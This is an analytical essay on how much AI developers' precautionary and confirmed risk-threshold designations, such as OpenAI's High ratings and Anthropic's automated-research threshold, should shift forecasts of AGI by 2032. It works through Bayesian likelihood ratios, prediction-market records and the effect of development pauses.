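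### OpenAI's "no" in September and "yes" in November

OpenAI's High level for AI self-improvement roughly means that a model could give each of the company's researchers the equivalent of a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant. GPT-6 Astra solved 32 of 41 debugging problems (78.05%) taken from OpenAI's own work. This was below OpenAI's indicative threshold, and OpenAI did not designate the model High in September 2026.

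The test has so few problems that each one is worth 2.4 percentage points. If they are a fair sample of debugging work, the 95% range for Astra's true success rate runs from about 63% to 88%. The score alone is therefore not enough to firmly rule out that Astra meets a threshold anywhere in that range. The test also covers only debugging and leaves out other research skills, such as choosing what to study.

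In November, OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at High in self-improvement. The September decision could still have been right, since it concerned an earlier model, but a forecaster who had moved an AGI date later because of it should have reversed at least part of that change within three months. When companies release new models this quickly, a decision not to designate one is weak evidence about the next.

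### When "not crossed" should raise a forecast

Suppose a model has a 40% chance of having crossed a threshold on automated research if the milestone is coming by the end of 2032, and a 10% chance if it is not. A developer with good tests reports "not crossed" for 5% of the models that have crossed and 90% of those that have not. That report then lowers a 30% forecast to 22.7%. If poor tests lead the developer to report "not crossed" for half of the models that have crossed, the forecast falls only to 26.9%. The reduction should be smaller in this case because the forecaster would often hear "not crossed" even after a crossing.

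The developer's stated confidence can matter more still. The next table splits "not crossed" into a confident answer and a doubtful one.

| Developer's answer | Chance if the milestone is coming by the end of 2032 | Chance if it is not | AGI forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly not crossed | 40% | 65% | 20.9% |
| Not crossed, with low confidence | 35% | 25% | 37.5% |
| Crossed | 25% | 10% | 51.7% |

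Someone who hears only "not crossed" should lower the forecast from 30% to 26.3%. If they also hear that the developer was unsure, they should raise it to 37.5%, because in this example doubt is more common when models are close to the threshold. The average over all three answers is still 30%, so the rule holds. If the developer is unsure only because its tests are bad, and would be just as unsure in either kind of future, the doubtful answer should leave the forecast at 30%.

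Anthropic's doubts in 2026 had two causes. Its tests had stopped working because its models beat the best human scores, and its private estimate of the speedup was close to the threshold. How much a forecaster should update also depends on what they expected. Mowshowitz notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anyone who shared that view and then learned of METR's figure of 1.97 should have moved their AGI forecast earlier, even though Anthropic's official answer was still "not crossed".

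## How large the update should be

A precautionary designation should usually add between 0.5 and 3 percentage points to a 30% forecast of AGI by the end of 2032. The exact amount depends mostly on how readily the developer designates models that have not crossed the threshold, and on how much of the evidence the forecaster has already seen.

### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row of the next table changes one assumption in the baseline example and leaves the others alone. All the probabilities are illustrative.

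| Assumption changed | Likelihood ratio | AGI forecast after a designation |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 1.14 | 32.8% |
| False-alarm rate of 10% instead of 40% | 1.32 | 36.1% |
| False-alarm rate of 80% | 1.03 | 30.5% |
| Developer designates 75% of crossed models instead of 95% | 1.10 | 32.0% |
| Stronger link to AGI (crossing chances of 60% and 30% instead of 50% and 35%) | 1.29 | 35.6% |
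| Weaker link to AGI (45% and 40%) | 1.04 | 30.9% |
| Forecaster already knew half the evidence | 1.07 | 31.4% |
| Forecaster already knew all the evidence | 1.00 | 30.0% |

In the last two rows, the 30% starting point already includes what the forecaster knew. Half the evidence has half the weight in decibans, so the remaining ratio is the square root of 1.14.

The false-alarm rate affects the forecast most, changing it by 5.6 points between its two values. The link between a crossing and AGI changes it by 4.7 points. Whether the developer misses some models that have crossed matters much less. Errors that push the forecast in the same direction add up. The forecast is 42.4% with a false-alarm rate of 10% and the stronger link, but only 30.2% with a rate of 80% and the weaker link.

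Real designations belong in different rows. OpenAI's repeated biology ratings after July 2025 had a high false-alarm rate and were unsurprising to anyone following the subject, so they justified half a point at most. Its August 2026 notice about Astra justified at least the baseline update, because OpenAI slowed its own work based on results outsiders had not seen. The High cybersecurity rating for GPT-5.3-Codex probably falls in between, since OpenAI published the main scores with it.

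The size of the update also depends on the starting forecast. A likelihood ratio of 1.14 moves a forecast of 50% to 53.3%, but moves 10% only to 11.2% and 90% only to 91.1%.

### How surprising past designations were

A forecaster who saw a designation coming cannot learn much from it. The futures that contain both the designation and early AGI cannot outnumber the futures that contain early AGI, so:

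P(S|D) ≤ P(S) / P(D)

If a forecaster gave a designation a 95% chance beforehand, the designation cannot justify raising a 30% forecast above 31.6%, whatever the false-alarm rate. The limit is 50% if they gave it a 60% chance, and there is no limit if they gave it 30% or less. The probabilities people published before a designation therefore limit how far they should have raised their forecasts afterwards.

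The best record comes from a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, it asked 421 respondents whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings by the end of 2025. The research group Epoch AI later compared the answers with what happened. For Anthropic, there are only small markets on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, such as *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3* and *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-4 or higher*.

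| Event by the end of 2025 | Probability beforehand | Forecasters | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI reports High for CBRN weapons | 30% | Survey median | Yes, as a precaution |
| OpenAI reports Medium for cybersecurity | 60% | Survey median | Yes |
| OpenAI reports Medium for model autonomy | 65% | Survey median | Yes |
| OpenAI reports High for persuasion | 40% | Survey median | OpenAI dropped the category |
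| Anthropic announces ASL-3 | 59% | 20 traders, date unknown | Activated as a precaution, result disputed |
| Anthropic announces ASL-4 or higher | 6% | Nine traders, date unknown | No |

The ASL-3 price is close to the 62% chance that the baseline example gives to a designation. OpenAI's High rating for weapons was the bigger surprise. Epoch AI thinks respondents erred mainly by underestimating how much AI could help non-experts, and writes that GPT-5.2 "seems to have met this bar". But OpenAI's biology ratings in 2025 were precautionary, so respondents may have mispredicted only the rating and not the capability. Some had also expected OpenAI to avoid reporting higher risks, so part of the surprise was the company's willingness to report them.

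A surprising designation can justify a large update but doesn't always, because the size depends on which of these mistakes the forecaster made. Suppose two forecasters both gave the High rating a 30% chance and AGI by the end of 2032 a 30% chance, and both think a crossing is 1.43 times as likely if AGI is coming by then as if it isn't. The first expected OpenAI to designate only 10% of models that had not crossed the threshold, and so gave a crossing about a 24% chance. This forecaster's AGI estimate should rise to 35.3%. The second expected a false-alarm rate of 25% and gave a crossing only a 7% chance. This forecaster's estimate should rise to just 31.3%, because the designation is probably a false alarm.

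Some of the surprise came before the ChatGPT agent launch. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models were on the cusp of the High level and repeated the warning in June, so anyone following its announcements would already have raised a 30% estimate.

Other published probabilities are weak evidence. Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI* (2024) is the same weapons question on another forecasting site. One copy of the page shows 40% from nine forecasters, and another copy shows 10%. Manifold's *When will Anthropic reach or surpass ASL-4* had five traders, who at one point gave a 50% chance of ASL-4 before the first half of 2028 and 48% before the second half. Those two probabilities are inconsistent, because the chance of reaching ASL-4 cannot fall as the deadline moves later.

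The wording of the questions also made them hard to resolve. Manifold's ASL-3 question required an announcement "without hedging", so its creator delayed resolving it after Anthropic activated ASL-3 without deciding whether Claude Opus 4 needed it. In a similar dispute on Manifold, one trader argued that having to deploy ASL-3 precautions makes a model ASL-3. AI Digest at first expected to mark its weapons question as ambiguous because OpenAI had rewritten its framework, but counted it as a yes in the final analysis. To measure surprise properly, a forecaster should record separate probabilities for the precautionary announcement and a confirmed crossing before either happens.

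### What moves published timelines

If designations were strong evidence about AGI, forecasters who revise their timelines every few months should react to them. The AI Futures Project shortened its timelines only slightly in its update of 16 August 2026, published nine days after OpenAI's notice about Astra. The project predicts the Automated Coder from three measures: how much AI speeds up coding at the leading companies, how much revenue those companies earn, and how long a coding task models can complete.

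The project's preferred method uses the coding speedup. For a simple version of it, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimates that AI now makes coding 2 times as fast, that the gain above 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a speedup of 20. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. A designation could change that date only by changing someone's estimate of one of those three numbers.

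The timing of that update is weak evidence, because other work had delayed it and the forecasters may have settled most of it before 7 August. Their other revisions follow the same pattern. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecasters cited METR's new measurements of task length, a faster estimated trend, and how impressive they found Claude Opus 4.6. They did not list OpenAI's first High cybersecurity rating, issued two months earlier, among their reasons.

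The largest revision came on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group names METR's report on Anthropic as the biggest single reason for the revision. They take the report to mean that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to, and even under their most aggressive model, the chance of such a speedup by November was less than 4%. Mowshowitz also writes that the report moved many people towards shorter timelines.

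These forecasters are a small group who share a method, so their response cannot settle how everyone should respond. But they updated because of a measurement of the pace of research, which had surprised them and was directly relevant to the milestone they were forecasting. When they can see such measurements, they learn little more from a developer's decision about a risk tier.

Conditional forecasts could test this directly. The Forecasting Research Institute could ask its panel for the probability of AGI by the end of 2032 if OpenAI rates a model Critical in AI self-improvement during the next year, and if it does not. The difference would show how much weight the panel gives to the designation. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, which makes it easy to ask many questions of this kind,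 but it lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges.

### From percentage points to months

People usually discuss timelines as dates, so it helps to convert the update into months. Suppose that from the end of 2026 the milestone has the same chance of arriving in each year, provided it has not already arrived. A 30% chance over six years then means about 5.8% a year:

(1 − 0.058)⁶ ≈ 0.70

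At that rate the median is 11.7 years away, in August 2038.

One way to apply the baseline designation is to reweight the outcomes. The probability of AGI by the end of 2032 rises from 30% to 32.8%, and the probability of everything later falls from 70% to 67.2%. The relative chances of different dates within each period stay the same. After 2032, the remaining probability shrinks by 5.8% a year, so it takes 4.97 years to fall from 67.2% to 50%, where the median lies, compared with 5.66 years from the original 70%. The median moves about 8 months earlier, to December 2037.

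The other way is to scale the yearly chance. A forecast of 32.8% over six years requires about 6.4% a year. If that higher chance also applies after 2032, the median moves about 14 months earlier, to June 2037.

| Likelihood ratio | Chance of AGI by the end of 2032 | Median moves earlier by reweighting | Median moves earlier by scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.03 | 30.5% | 1.6 months | 3 months |
| 1.14 | 32.8% | 8 months | 14 months |
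| 1.32 | 36.1% | 19 months | 29 months |

Both methods give the same chance of AGI by the end of 2032 but different chances for later years. Reweighting leaves the yearly chance after 2032 at 5.8%, while scaling raises it permanently.

Reweighting follows directly from the Bayesian calculation, which compared AGI by the end of 2032 with AGI later or never. But it treats AGI in 2033 the same as AGI in 2060. A designation made today should be about as likely if AGI arrives in January 2033 as if it arrives a month earlier, so the sharp break at the end of 2032 is artificial. Scaling avoids the break by treating the designation as evidence about the general pace of progress, but it assumes that this pace lasts. If the designation mainly reflects a short-lived advance, scaling overstates the change. The right figure is probably between the results of the two methods.

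The shift in months also looks large because the starting forecast is so spread out. When each year has only a 6% chance, a small change in probability moves the median a long way. If the median were instead the end of 2028, with a constant yearly chance before and after it, a ratio of 1.14 would bring it forward by only about two months by either method. An eight-month shift could therefore result from weak evidence if the forecaster was very uncertain to begin with.

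### When a designation delays AGI

A designation can also delay AGI. It may lead a company to pause training, use computing power for monitoring or restrict access to a model. The designation suggests that AI is more capable, but these delays reduce the resulting update toward earlier AGI.

OpenAI's account of Astra gives the clearest figures, but the break-in at Hugging Face caused some of the delay:

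| What OpenAI slowed | How long | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Some frontier training, including some for Astra | Two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in |
| Large reinforcement learning run for future versions of Astra | More than two weeks, ending on 28 August | New security rules after the break-in and Astra's early results |
| Internal work on Astra without the stricter security | From 7 August, length not stated | The precautionary designation |
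| Parts of Astra's development and release | "Several weeks" | Stronger protections against misuse and unauthorised actions |

OpenAI says the two-week pause was to harden its training systems after the break-in, so that pause would have happened without the designation. The hold on the large run has more than one cause, and OpenAI did not say in its August notice how much work on Astra the new security controls stopped.

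The launch date still limits how much the delay could have affected the forecast. OpenAI published Astra's system card at launch on 3 September, 27 days after the notice, so the designation delayed the release by less than a month. Research may have been delayed less, because OpenAI continued smaller-scale work and its rivals did not stop. Even if the designation pushed back every possible AGI date by a full month, it would lower the 30% forecast by only about a third of a percentage point. The baseline forecast would end at 32.4% instead of 32.8%. With a false-alarm rate of 80%, however, it would end at 30.2% instead of 30.5%, so the delay would cancel more than half of the update.

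Permanent safety measures could matter more than pauses. If monitoring and stricter security slowed research by 2% for six years, research would be about 1.4 months behind by the end of 2032. The 2% is an invented figure. OpenAI has published how much computing its monitoring uses, but not how it affects the speed of research. Better monitoring might instead save time by catching failed experiments early.

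Restricting access to Astra's most advanced hacking features does little to delay a milestone about general professional work. A company that withheld a whole model could delay the Institute's milestone, which requires a commercially available system, but it would not delay the date when a capable enough system first exists inside the company.

Whether to adjust for delays depends on what the forecast assumes. Since August, the AI Futures Project has predicted what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Under that assumption, a designation can still count as evidence of capability, but any pauses it causes are irrelevant. A forecast of when AGI will arrive has to include both the evidence of capability and the pauses.

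### When a larger update is right

A developer's doubt alone doesn't justify an update well above three points. The designation should also be one the forecaster had considered unlikely, because otherwise it can justify only a small update. The case for a larger update is stronger if the developer relied on results that nobody else has seen. Such an update should be provisional, because the forecaster should replace the designation with the results once they come out, as with Astra in September.

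The effects of confirmation and subject matter are easier to calculate. The next table uses the baseline crossing chances for weapons or hacking. For automated research, it uses a 40% chance that a model has crossed if AGI is coming by the end of 2032 and a 10% chance if it is not. The false-alarm rate is 40% for a precautionary designation and 5% for a confirmed one.

| Threshold | AGI forecast after a precautionary designation | AGI forecast after a confirmed designation |
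|---|---|---|
| Weapons or hacking | 32.8% | 37.0% |
| Automated research | 36.9% | 55.7% |

Only a confirmed finding that a model has crossed a threshold for automated AI research moves the forecast by more than ten points. AI that speeds up AI research is a route to AGI as well as a sign of it, so crossing such a threshold should be much more common when AGI is near. Most of this effect disappears if the developer reports only that it cannot rule out a crossing.

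Anthropic's amended stock market filing of 10 November 2026 is a difficult example. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic stated in the filing that it had met its automated-research threshold and dropped the sentence saying that none of its current models exceeded it. But Anthropic based this determination on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, not on what it had seen in current models. A day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had said that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

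The two statements are compatible, because Anthropic's policy counts a doubling of progress that the company either observes or expects. The rule is reasonable because benchmark scores lag behind the research that produced them, so a company that waited for a clear trend could act too late. For a forecaster, though, the finding sounds confirmed but is closer to a timeline forecast by a company with excellent private information. It does not place any particular model in a tier.

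Outsiders mostly lack the evidence needed to decide how much weight to give the filing's statement about future models. The filing does not name these models, give a date or quantify the acceleration Anthropic expects from them. METR says the material Anthropic redacted from its assessment includes forecasts for future models. Zinner also notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by 15 July, although METR considered it plausible that it had.

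The 55.7% in the table would therefore be too high for most readers, and much too high for anyone who had followed the preceding week's news. Anthropic told investors on 2 November that it might imminently meet the threshold, METR published its measurements on 5 November, and Cotra concluded the next day that the company had already crossed the threshold. Someone who had moved to 50% because of these events and gave the determination an 80% chance could not go above 62.5% under the earlier limit. They should probably have stayed within a few points of 50%.

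Someone who had ignored AI since the summer had much more to learn from Anthropic's determination. It came 15 months before February 2028, when two forecasters on Metaculus' *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system has reached* (2025) had expected AI R&D-5, the nearest equivalent in Anthropic's old policy. The old and new thresholds differ, and two forecasters are too few to show a consensus, but a determination earlier than forecast fits the other evidence from that month.

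*Will Anthropic make a formal public ASL-4-equivalent capability-threshold determination*, a question from the AI forecasting company FutureSearch, shows how much the form of a finding matters. It requires Anthropic to state that a model has crossed a higher threshold, or to activate equivalent safeguards, before 21 May 2027. FutureSearch treats the November filing as a strong precursor, but not as enough to settle the question. If Anthropic later says that a specific model has crossed the threshold, a forecaster should react mainly to any new measurements behind that statement.

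### The argument from past underestimates

The estimates so far could all be too cautious, because forecasters have underestimated AI for years and discounting designations may be another way of doing so. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it, but by less.

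Even Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted in August 2025 that AI would score only 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the level of a Millennium Prize problem until about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected models to complete software tasks of three to four hours with 80% reliability by the end of the year. By Todd's account, models had already reached three hours in April.

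The argument is stronger when there are several warnings. A sceptic can blame one designation on a saturated test, another on a cautious company and a third on publicity. Each explanation may be plausible, but someone who always finds one will never change their forecast, even if models are crossing one threshold after another. The people who gave OpenAI's weapons rating a 30% chance may have reasoned this way.

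Todd's evidence is a good reason for many people to raise their starting forecast, which is 30% here, but not their likelihood ratio. Underestimating FrontierMath scores does not change how often a company designates models that have not crossed a threshold. If past errors show that a forecaster should have started at 45%, the correction adds 15 points. The baseline designation then raises the forecast to 48.2%, a rise of 3.2 points instead of 2.8. A forecaster who inflated the ratio to make up for a low starting point would correct the same mistake again at every new designation.

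Saturation, caution and publicity make the designation weaker evidence of progress, but they leave most of the test results intact. A forecaster can therefore discount the designations without explaining away all the evidence, and will still see rapid improvement in the test results if it is happening.

Forecasters have also underestimated AI less consistently than Todd's title suggests. The median respondent to the AI Digest survey predicted 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, respondents expected 88% and models reached 80.9%. Respondents did badly underestimate hacking scores and AI companies' revenue. Cotra, who finished third, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she had done fine on OpenAI's risk levels but badly underestimated revenue.

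People with aggressive timelines had even less reason to revise upwards for most of this period. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI capabilities taking off rapidly in 2027. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this to about 75%. November's evidence has weakened that counterexample. Lifland and colleagues read METR's report as showing that the acceleration due to AI is now five months ahead of the scenario.

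Epoch AI's analysis gives a more lasting reason to update only slightly. Respondents who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 made more aggressive benchmark predictions than the rest, but were about as accurate overall, so a year of results did little to show which group was right about the long run. Some people with long timelines expect benchmark scores to rise as fast as others do, but doubt that the scores mean AGI is near. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued for timelines of several decades. Someone with his view may expect models to cross the same weapons and hacking thresholds on the same dates whether AGI is five years away or thirty, so even a confirmed designation would have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Evidence that AI had begun to do the work benchmarks leave out, such as METR's measurements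 of research at Anthropic, would be much harder to reconcile with that view.
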